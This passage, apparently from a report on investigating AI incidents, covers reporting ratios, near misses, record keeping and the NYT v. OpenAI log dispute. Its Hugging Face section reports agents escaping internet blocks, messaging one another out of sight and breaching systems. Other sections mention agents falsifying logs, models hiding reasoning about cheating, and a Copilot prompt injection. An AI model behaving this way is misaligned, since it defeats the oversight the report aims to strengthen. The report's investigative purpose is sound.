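The reporting odds ratio, (a/b) ÷ (c/d), is a closely related measure and equals 3.9 here. It has the same form as the odds ratio in a case-control study, but its controls are reports of other harms rather than harmless conversations.

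The ratio has one great advantage, which is that general underreporting cancels out. If one in ten of X's harms of every kind reached the database and only one in 100 of its competitors' did, the shares would stay the same. But several other things can distort it:

- Publicity about one harm. Suppose X originally had nine self-harm reports, and a lawsuit then prompted nine more people to report old cases. The ratio would rise from about 1.8 to 3, although X had not changed. Drug-safety researchers call this notoriety bias.
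- Reports of other harms. If 60 people complained about X's handling of copyright, self-harm would drop to 15 percent of its reports and the ratio to 1.5.
- Different uses. A companion app may receive more self-harm reports than a coding assistant because more of its users discuss their feelings, even if it handles each such conversation better.
- Duplicates. If one suicide appears as four entries because the press covered the trial, it counts four times.

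The ratio also can't detect a product that is uniformly worse than its competitors. If X caused every kind of harm ten times as often as they did, all its ratios would still be 1.

The small number of reports is another obstacle. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs linked to muscle breakdown, recognized a signal only if a drug had more than 100 reports of that side effect, among other conditions. In the count that gave Tesla 39 entries, every company had fewer than 100 entries for all harms combined. For now, a high ratio in an AI database is a reason to examine a product more closely, but there is little reason to stop examining a product because its ratio is low.

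### Using a database in one investigation

In the case of the parent whose assistant recommended an adult dose of fever medicine for a child, an investigator can start by searching for precedents. A single verified entry about the same assistant making this mistake would refute a claim that it had never happened before. An older entry about another company's assistant is weaker evidence, but can still show that the developer had reason to test for the problem.

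Finding no entries in an incident database is poor evidence of safety. If each wrong dose had a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the database, there would be a 61 percent chance that 500 wrong doses produced no entry.

Several database entries about the same kind of failure can provide a lower bound on the number of harms. The investigator first has to remove duplicates, safety tests, composite stories and the incident under investigation, then verify the rest, because entries record alleged harms. Suppose six verified cases of an assistant giving a wrong dose remain from the past year, and the assistant handles 100 million conversations a day. That is six in 36.5 billion conversations, or about one in 6 billion. This figure is useless as an estimate of the true rate because most wrong doses never reach the news, but it is enough to reject a developer's claim of one wrong dose per trillion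 conversations.

Entries can also suggest triggers. If four of the six reports mention that the assistant had searched the web, the investigator has reason to look at search results. The investigator can't tell from the database whether searching raises the risk, because it contains no harmless conversations for comparison. The investigator also can't rule out a trigger just because no report mentions it. Paeth and colleagues note that news reports often omit technical details, such as how the developer had configured the system. Testing a suspected trigger requires replays or a case-control comparison.

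## What do near misses and earlier warnings add?

If an AI assistant recommends the wrong dose for a child and a pharmacist catches the error before the child takes it, the event is a near miss and will probably never reach an incident database. Near misses usually outnumber harms, so an investigator who can count them may see that a behavior recurs, or is becoming more common, before it has hurt many people.

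Suppose an assistant's wrong doses harm an average of one child a month, and users catch an average of another 12 wrong doses a month before they do harm. (These figures are invented.) A fault then doubles both rates. To keep false alarms below 5 percent of months, the developer would have to set the alarm at four harms or 19 near misses in a month. In the first month after the fault, an alarm based on harms would have a 14 percent chance of going off, compared with 87 percent for one based on near misses.

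This works only if near misses double when harms do, which is not guaranteed.

### Near-crashes and crashes

Traffic researchers have tested whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes, using data from the 100-Car Study, which filmed ordinary drivers. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) compared the study's 68 crashes with 760 near-crashes, in which somebody had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision. They required that near-crashes have the same or similar causes as crashes, and that the two rise and fall together in different settings.

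Ideally the ratio between them is constant. Say that 30 crashes involved a distracted driver and 30 did not, and that drivers are distracted a quarter of the time in normal driving. The odds ratio for distraction is

(30/30) ÷ (1/3) = 3.

If there are ten near-crashes for every crash, with or without distraction, adding them leaves the estimate at (330/330) ÷ (1/3) = 3, and the larger numbers make it more precise. But if there are eight near-crashes per crash with distraction and 12 per crash without it, the estimate falls to (270/390) ÷ (1/3), or about 2.1.

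The real data only partly met the conditions. Crashes had an average of 2.0 contributing factors and near-crashes 2.1, and no factor appeared only in crashes. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23 percent higher expected number of crashes. However, the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic density, road alignment and surface condition. Combining crashes and near-crashes always produced lower odds ratios than using crashes alone, so Guo and colleagues recommend treating a combined estimate as a lower bound.

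One likely reason is that drivers reacted in 95 percent of near-crashes but in only 66 percent of crashes. Guo and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because they don't count the reaction as a risk factor. But distraction can prevent a reaction. A driver who never looks up from a phone has a crash instead of a near-crash, so near-crash data tend to understate the danger of phone use.

The severity of a near-crash is also hard to judge, because there is no impact to measure. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) used manual severity ratings of 2,000 near-crashes from a larger driving study. It found near-crashes useful for studying events of moderate and high severity, but left extreme crashes to future research. An investigator using minor AI failures to anticipate a catastrophic one should expect the same difficulty.

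With AI systems, the ratio can also change because the safeguards or the users change. In this invented example, the assistant gives 200 wrong doses every month:

| Situation | Near misses | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 190 | 10 |
| The developer adds a reminder to check the dose | 198 | 2 |
| Users come to trust the assistant and stop checking | 160 | 40 |

A count of near misses alone would rise by 4 percent when harm fell by 80 percent, and fall by 16 percent when harm quadrupled. Counting all 200 wrong doses avoids this misleading result, as long as the developer separately tracks how many of them lead to harm.

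### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known ratio comes from Herbert William Heinrich, an American pioneer of workplace safety, who proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many have concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom will reduce deaths in proportion.

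*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) calls that conclusion a myth. Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's data are lost. Even Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a later edition of Heinrich's book, told Manuele that the earlier editions were the only source available. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Manuele also found that Heinrich had changed the ratio between editions without explaining why.

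The objection to the causal claim matters more. Manuele describes a worker who died from a toxic gas after managers had cut the maintenance staff and declined to replace a failing alarm system. Halving the number of cut fingers at such a plant would not reduce the risk from the gas, but earlier gas leaks would be very relevant to judging that risk. Similarly, a coding agent's spelling mistakes are poor evidence about how often it will delete a database, but its attempts to delete files without permission are much better evidence.

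Heinrich's idea has some support. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018) used 13 years of data on more than 25,000 workplaces. Workplaces with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death over time, and the association was weaker for less severe incidents. But whether the data formed a triangle depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity. The study also compared different workplaces, so the association could exist partly because dangerous workplaces have more accidents of every kind.

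In aviation, the evidence was even weaker. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) concluded that nobody had shown that changes in the rate of incidents, or even of nonfatal accidents, predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents.

There is no universal ratio of near misses to harms that can be applied to AI. The 100-Car Study recorded about 11 near-crashes per crash. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm, or between four and five for each one that did. It also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as frequent as harms.

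### What pilots' reports can and can't measure

In October 1974, a United Airlines flight had a close call that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 near Washington that December, which killed all 92 people on board. United had shared the warning only internally. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily report dangerous situations to it. NASA removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report within ten days.

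NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. It received 107,879 in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The pandemic grounded many flights in 2020, so the 39 percent fall in reports that year doesn't mean that flying had become safer.

Dividing by the number of flights would not solve the problem, because the decision to report varies too. The FAA points out that some people don't know about the reporting system, that motivation to report differs between parts of the industry, and that NASA doesn't verify most reports. It advises against using the data to determine distributions or trends. The data are also filtered after reporting, since less than 20 percent of reports enter the database.

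The reports are better for finding hazards, since a single report can be enough to identify one. After NASA passed on a warning about confusing markings at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X on closed pavement and move it closer to the runway. NASA had sent 7,436 alerts of this kind by the end of 2023.

NASA also tried to measure rates by surveying pilots about safety-related events. The National Research Council reviewed the survey and concluded that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends, according to *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009). Some questions defined the event too vaguely, and others asked for facts that a pilot would not have known without analyzing the flight afterwards. A survey that asked chatbot users whether they had received "a dangerous answer" would have both problems, because the phrase is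 vague and many users who were told the wrong dose of a medicine would not know it.

Flight recorders are a better model for AI. Several airlines search the recorder data from every suitably equipped plane for specified events, such as an unusually steep descent. This gives them a count and a denominator, although they can't tell from the data what the pilot intended. A developer's logs can serve the same purpose if they cover all the relevant traffic.

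### When a near miss looks like a success

People who know about a near miss may still draw the wrong lesson from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Ratings for the near miss were similar to those for the success, and both differed significantly from those for the failure.

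In further experiments, people who had learned of a near miss made riskier choices than people who had not. Dillon and Tinsley found that those who had learned of one felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A lower estimate, if the near miss supported it, could have made the riskier choices reasonable.

The way a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Readers of an AI incident report may therefore respond differently to "the safeguard worked" than to "only one safeguard was left," even if both are true.

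Organizations also learn selectively. According to Georgetown University, a study of airline data from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines learned from near misses in categories already known to cause accidents. They may have failed to learn from other near misses. New kinds of AI behavior are likely to fall outside any recognized category.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how such judgments can build up over years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When a shuttle came back safely with some damage, engineers and managers decided that amount was an acceptable risk. Later flights with damage also came back safely, which seemed to confirm the decision, and the engineers and managers came to accept more damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In Vaughan's account, the people involved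 were mostly following NASA's procedures and did not think they were gambling.

The shuttle's 24 safe flights before *Challenger*'s last mission were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, 24 successes in a row are compatible with a loss rate of up to 12 percent per flight.

A baseline can make it easier to mistake a common event for a safe one. If agents have tried to leave their test environments in 5 percent of runs for months, an investigator can correctly report that a new attempt was not anomalous. A manager may then conclude that the attempt was not a problem, although the baseline measures only how common such attempts are.

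### The signals before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, 2026. The technical report that OpenAI published in August lists related behavior by its agents from the preceding two months:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in training tries to get around its internet block and fails | None |
| May 12–13 | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another | None |
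| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices at around this time |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to a run of the ExploitGym tests, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4 | Heavy activity by agents knocks out a shared software service | From July 5, responders find that agents have compromised the service, take it offline and block the weaknesses they know of |

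The report's timeline also includes a first trace from April 20. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were on the public internet again on July 8. OpenAI did not connect the agents with the attack until July 20.

These signals show that agents had communicated and reached the internet without permission at least six weeks before the July behavior, so July was not the first time they broke their restrictions. The report describes no earlier intrusion into another company's production systems on a comparable scale. An investigator who defines the July behavior as reaching the internet without permission will therefore find a precedent, but one who defines it as breaking into an outside company's servers may not.

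We can't calculate a rate from the signals because OpenAI doesn't report how many runs offered agents the same opportunity. OpenAI also compiled the list after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The June 27 alert stands out now, but we can't judge how it looked at the time without knowing how many similar alerts the staff received and how many were harmless. METR and Redwood Research's outside inquiry doesn't provide the missing baseline, since the period it covered began on June 26.

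The May near misses meet the first of Guo and colleagues' conditions reasonably well, because in both May and July agents looked for a way around their restrictions when they couldn't complete a task as intended. Whether they meet the second condition is much more doubtful, because the model was still learning. OpenAI's review found that agents' attempts to probe their surroundings became more common during part of a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. Training had rewarded some of these attempts. The near misses may therefore have helped to cause the later harm, and a rate measured in May would have been too low a baseline for July.

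The agents' behavior after the restart is stronger evidence. OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but agents got back onto the internet within about a day. This suggests that those weaknesses were not the whole explanation, and that the behavior came from the combination of the models and the tests. It would probably have continued until OpenAI changed the models or the tests.

Before the attack, several people at OpenAI had seen that the agents were willing to break their restrictions. OpenAI describes the attack as "an outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of events. That may be fair for the attack as a whole, but it is a poor description of the agents' willingness to break restrictions.

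Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI's report says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board or how much the communication mattered. This fits Vaughan's idea of "structural secrecy", in which an organization's divisions can unintentionally keep information from the people who need it. The case for normalization of deviance, another of Vaughan's ideas, is less clear. OpenAI doesn't explain why staff thought the June run could continue, and one such decision is weak evidence of a gradual shift in standards.

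### Events without harm in AI databases

Public databases file near misses in different places. The AI Incident Database counts them as incidents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, added a separate category, the issue, for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected yet. The OECD requires actual harm for an incident, so it files near misses as hazards. For the fever-medicine assistant, the categories would work like this:

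| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| A child becomes ill after taking the wrong dose | Incident | Incident |
| A pharmacist catches the wrong dose in time | Incident | Hazard |
| Researchers show that the assistant could give a wrong dose | Issue | Hazard |

The AI Incident Database groups near misses with harms, and the OECD groups them with risks that have not yet led to any event. An investigator who wants to count near misses therefore can't use either database's categories directly.

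People can disagree about whether something is an issue or an incident. McGregor and colleagues had at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, but no known case of the system misidentifying a Palestinian. The reports had been left out of the database pending such a case. One could argue that the surveillance itself was a harm, which would already make the system's use an incident. Filing the reports as issues keeps them available without deciding whether the surveillance was an incident.

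McGregor and colleagues also introduced the variant, an incident that involves the same AI system as one already in the database, has the same causes and does similar harm. If the assistant gave wrong doses to 50 more families for the same reason, editors could attach 50 variants to the original entry instead of writing 50 new entries. This would help an investigator see that a failure recurs.

The databases contain few events without harm. The OECD monitor had about 0.6 hazards per incident when Mengesha and colleagues counted them, whereas the 100-Car Study had 11 near-crashes per crash. The simpler explanation is that journalists seldom hear about a mistake that someone caught in time, though AI systems might really have fewer near misses.

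### Near-miss reporting for AI

Wei and Heim recommend that governments and industry bodies consider accepting reports of AI near misses from employees, users and outside experts. They looked at reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. Legal duties to report mostly cover serious harms, while near-miss systems are usually voluntary. They found agreement in the research they reviewed that people should not face punishment for reporting their own near misses, and that a system needs a clear definition of what to report.

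NASA's aviation reporting system is the usual model, partly because NASA has no power to punish airlines, but the approach has not always worked as well in other industries. The US rail regulator set up a similar program, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies may be just as reluctant to take part. Wei and Heim point out that these companies compete closely and already withhold technical details. They also note that the AI industry has almost no labor unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programs.

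In 2026, several organizations voluntarily published reports of near misses, such as the UK AI Security Institute's report on malicious code that a maintainer refused. These reports are valuable for finding hazards, but each organization decided what to search for and count, so their combined figures would not give a rate.

OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if its monitoring of models' reasoning produces a severe alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied to the June 27 alert, it would have called for a pause, because responders had already confirmed that the agents' activity was real.

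## Which records does an investigator need, and who holds them?

Staff can check an alert within 30 minutes because the logs are recent and belong to their own company. An outside investigator usually arrives weeks or months later and has to ask several companies for records, some of which may no longer exist.

### Matching records to causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three kinds. System factors are fixed properties of the agent, such as its training data, system prompt and scaffolding (the software that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular use. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. This last term describes observable behavior and does not assume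 a human-like mind.

For the wrong dose of fever medicine, a system factor might be the instruction to be brief, and a contextual factor might be the web page that listed adult doses. The cognitive error could be any of several. The assistant may have overlooked the child's age, read it without connecting it to the dose, decided not to ask about weight, or worked out the right dose and then written the wrong one. Different records help to test these explanations:

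| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs | Company that runs the product | System factors |
| User's messages, pages and files the model read | Company that runs the product, sometimes the user | Contextual factors |
| Model's reasoning, replies and actions | Developer or company that runs the product | All three |
| Training records, change logs | Developer | System factors |
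| Exact model version, settings, access to the model | Developer | All three, through replay |
| Tool versions, permissions, errors | Tool's operator, sometimes the user | Contextual factors |

The model's written reasoning is often the best evidence of a cognitive error, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues point out that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. The investigator therefore needs the training records partly to decide how far to trust the reasoning.

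Published accounts rarely give investigators enough detail. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed to stop both the email and the leak, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for its user's request or had recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. To distinguish between these faults, an investigator would need records of the model's reasoning and the prompts it received along the way.

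Ezell and colleagues propose two levels of disclosure. An incident report would give the exact model and system version, the temperature and seed, the tools involved, and logs without personal details. The developer would keep the complete logs and records of each tool's state before, during and after the incident, and share them if an investigator asked.

If someone attacked the agent, the investigator needs more records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026), a proposal that drew on 23 experts, lists what to record when an attacker compromises an agent. The list includes every read from and write to the agent's memory, because an attacker may have planted a false note there long before the harm. It also includes the identity under which the agent made each tool call, which can show whether the agent was using a particular person's permissions.

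Under the proposal, a report would also state which tools were available to the agent and which it used, and how much autonomy its designers intended and how much it had at each step. An investigator calculating a baseline rate can use the list of available tools to decide which runs belong in the denominator.

Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. A record of where an agent clicked on the screen is of little use unless somebody can establish what was there, such as an "approve" button. Agents may also falsify logs, as some did in the transcripts that METR examined, so Pustozerova and colleagues want developers to store logs in a form that resists tampering.

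### What an incident file leaves out

With all these records, an investigator might explain one wrong dose in detail and still not know whether it was the assistant's only one that year or one of 10,000. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, how to determine whether an incident generalizes is an open research question. To answer it, the developer needs some records that are not about the incident, and has to start keeping them before the incident happens.

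The most useful record is a random sample of ordinary conversations. If an assistant handles 100 million conversations a day and the developer keeps one in 10,000, the sample will contain 3.65 million after a year. The situation that led to the wrong dose arises once in 100,000 conversations, so it should appear in the sample about 37 times. That is enough to provide some controls and to estimate how common the situation is to within about 40 percent, but too few to measure the failure rate, because at 3 percent the 37 conversations would contain about one wrong dose. Investigators can measure that rate by replay.

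Usage counts are much easier to keep because they contain no text. For each day, the developer can record the number of conversations by model version, system prompt, available tools, length and product. The developer can still use these counts as a denominator after deleting the conversations. But very narrow categories could expose people. If only one customer used a certain tool on a certain day, the count describes that customer. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend making the categories in incident reports broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports, and the same precaution would suit usage counts.

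The investigator also needs the details of the search that found the harmful cases: the search terms, the detector's version and threshold, the dates covered and any records it skipped. Anthropic's July 2026 search missed a set of transcripts, and OpenAI's first set of transcripts for METR and Redwood came from a search for signs of the intrusion. Both facts limit what the transcripts can show, but an investigator couldn't learn either one by reading them.

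The developer also has to preserve the model version and the software that ran it, because investigators need both to replay the incident. It can withdraw a model from public use and still keep a copy for investigators.

### How records disappear

Routine deletion removes many of these records before anyone asks for them. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic kept organizations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a usage policy violation. OpenAI told a court in May 2026 that it keeps even material marked for deletion for 30 days. Companies revise their retention policies, so the investigator needs the version that applied on the day of the incident.

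Keeping violations longer than other conversations makes sense for enforcement, but it makes a baseline harder to establish. Two months after an incident, the developer may still have the conversations it flagged but none of the harmless ones from the same week. Almost every surviving conversation then looks bad, and the investigator has no controls to compare the cases with.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer stores none of their data unless the law requires it. The only copy of a conversation, if one exists, may then be in the customer's own system. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who can get these contracts. They also suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported an incident.

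Privacy is a good reason to delete conversations. A parent who asks about a sick child, for example, may not want a stranger to read the exchange years later. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company's system solely to force it to reveal confidential information in the incident report. They recommend deciding separately what a company must log and what it must disclose, since an investigator may need far more detail than the public.

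On-site access can protect both interests, because outsiders read the records without taking them away. But the developer still controls the machines and often chooses which records the outsiders see. For example, METR and Redwood's investigators could ask OpenAI for data but couldn't retrieve it themselves.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

A copyright case shows how hard it can be to get a baseline, even with a court's help. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached to its complaint, as Exhibit J, outputs that closely copied its articles. OpenAI responded that these outputs were "highly anomalous" and that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024). In a motion quoted in Techdirt's *OpenAI’s Motion To Dismiss Highlights Just How Weak NYT’s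 Copyright Case*, OpenAI said the effort took "tens of thousands of attempts." The newspaper replied that the opening words or sentences of an article were enough to get the models to reproduce it, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

Both sides could be right, because copies could be rare among all the newspaper's attempts but typical for one kind of prompt. Suppose the newspaper made 20,000 attempts and got 100 copied articles, an average success rate of 0.5 percent (the figures are invented). If the first 19,900 attempts failed and the last 100 all used a method that worked, that method succeeded every time.

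A full record of the attempts would settle this, and here the newspaper's side would have it, not the developer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to make the plaintiffs produce the prompts and outputs used to create Exhibit J. If that material includes the failed attempts, it contains the missing denominator, which is the total number of attempts.

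OpenAI has the records of ordinary use. It retains tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses old conversations, leaving only limited metadata, such as the date, searchable. It said it could not find every mention of The Times without decompressing billions of conversations, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. The Times and the other publishers in the case proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

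They then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work, with metadata about the rest. It argued that removing names does not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. In November 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

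The full sample is better for estimating a rate. OpenAI's plan would have preserved the denominator, but the publishers could not have read the unmatched conversations to see how much copying the search had missed.

### What 20 million conversations can show

By OpenAI's account, the publishers and their expert estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations had some specific relevance to their claims. The table applies that estimate to the three proposed samples. The last column uses the rule of three to give the upper 95 percent limit on the rate of copying if a sample contained no copied articles:

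| Random sample | Relevant conversations expected | Upper limit if none contains a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200–1,200 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 120 million | 1,200–7,200 | 1 in 40 million |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000–84,000 | 1 in 467 million |

Twenty million conversations are enough to estimate how often a relevant conversation occurs, since even if only 200 relevant ones were found, the standard error of that count would be about 7 percent. They are less useful for very rare outputs. If OpenAI had 20 billion conversations, a sample without any copied articles would be compatible with up to 3,000 copies in the full collection. An output that occurred 500 times there would have a 61 percent chance of not appearing in the sample.

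The sample also can't show much about prompts that few people use. Suppose 40 of the 20 million conversations began with the opening of a news article, and ChatGPT copied the rest of the article in 20 of them. The overall rate would be one in a million, but the rate for those prompts would be 50 percent, with a confidence interval from 34 to 66 percent. An investigator could measure the rate for the newspaper's prompts much more precisely by replaying them on a preserved copy of the model.

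Even a perfect random sample describes only the conversations it was drawn from. The 20 million logs came from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI also introduced a filter to block copied text, so the sample may combine two baselines, one from before the filter and one from after. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the filter.

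### The conversations that were missing

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample and substituted others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10 percent of the sample, although these two figures add up to about 9 percent.

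Replacing 10 percent of a sample does little damage if the lost conversations resembled the rest. The measured rate of copying would be half the true rate only if the lost conversations were 11 times as likely as the others to contain a copy. That could happen if the losses depended on the conversations' content. The News Plaintiffs allege such a bias. They say the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved text from the web, which is one way their articles reached users.

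Conversations deleted before anyone chose the sample create greater uncertainty. The publishers say that after the lawsuit began, OpenAI destroyed billions of them, including ones users had deleted, along with nearly all its API logs. On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete, and later denied its request to reconsider (Wang, 2025, *Order*). People who delete their chats may use ChatGPT differently from people who don't, and investigators can't measure that difference from the surviving conversations.

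Redactions can hide cases too. OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, more than 1,000 for each conversation, and Wang called the data "unusable," according to the motion. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January, but the publishers say it still obscures some of their names and web domains. If so, a search for their articles would be more likely to miss cases, and a low count would be weaker evidence that there were few.

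The 88 million older logs can't simply replace the sample. According to the publishers, OpenAI had assembled 78 million of them by June 2023 and later told the court that the collection was unrepresentative. If that is correct, these logs can show that ChatGPT copied articles but not how often it did so in ordinary use.

The publishers' experts also had difficulty inspecting training data in a secure room in 2024. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and later said that OpenAI engineers had erased the experts' programs and search results from one machine.

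*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports the publishers' most serious allegation, that an employee's testimony contradicted OpenAI's earlier statements about what it had been able to search. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and defended the time and money it had spent on producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Whichever side is right, an investigator who accepts a sample because the developer says a full search is impossible should ask for evidence of that, such as a list of the searches the company has already run.

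### What the law requires

Most investigators have no court order and depend on what the law makes companies keep and report. The main rules cover different companies and events:

| Rule | Who has to report | What triggers a report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | Applies from August 2, 2026, but related requirements come later |
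| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, a security breach or loss of control | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Similar events to SB 53 | Starts in 2027 |

Reports under Article 55 go to the EU's AI Office, and reports under Article 73 usually go to national authorities. Under an amended rule, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office instead. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 does not require a report if an attacker takes over an agent but causes none of the kinds of harm the Act lists.

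Until the Act's logging requirements take effect, a company may also have to report an incident without having had to keep the logs that would explain it. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including the requirement to keep automatic logs for at least six months. These requirements now take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I.

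Six months may also be too short. Anthropic did not learn of its January 2026 break-in until August, by which time a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues raise the same problem with attacks that build up gradually, for instance through small changes to an agent's memory.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice gives developers a more detailed way to meet Article 55. Under a 2025 draft, developers would provide the chain of events that led to an incident and a root cause analysis, as far as they could reconstruct them. Pustozerova and colleagues say the code accounts for the fact that developers can't reconstruct everything afterwards, which is a reason to decide in advance what to record.

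Few comparable duties exist outside the EU and these two states. Wei and Heim also listed China and South Korea in November 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues wrote that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. They may be counting different kinds of duty, since China's rule requires companies to report illegal content.

None of these rules appears to require a denominator. Individual events trigger the duties to report, so a company could describe an incident fully without saying how many comparable conversations went well. The AI Act and the code of practice also require some companies to collect and analyze data after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how to analyze it.

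Regulators could obtain denominators by asking for four figures with each report: how many conversations the same version handled in the previous month, how many were in a stated comparison class, how many of them reviewers checked, and how many harmful ones the reviewers found. These figures would not reveal what users wrote, but a company might still object that its usage numbers are a trade secret.

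## How is the evidence weighed into a finding?

Suppose a developer reports that one of the 200 conversations since its last update ended in a harmful output. An investigator who suspects that the update introduced a fault could calculate how unlikely that output would be without one. But a fault may be unlikely too, so the investigator has to compare how well each explanation predicts the evidence and consider how plausible each one was beforehand.

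### Comparing two explanations

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Say that the system normally produces one harmful output in 10,000 conversations, and that the suspected fault would raise this to one in 100. (The figures are invented.) If the conversations are independent, the probabilities of exactly one harmful output in 200 are

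with the fault: 200 × 0.01 × 0.99^199 = 0.271

without it: 200 × 0.0001 × 0.9999^199 = 0.0196.

Dividing the first by the second gives about 14, so the evidence favors the fault by 14 to 1.

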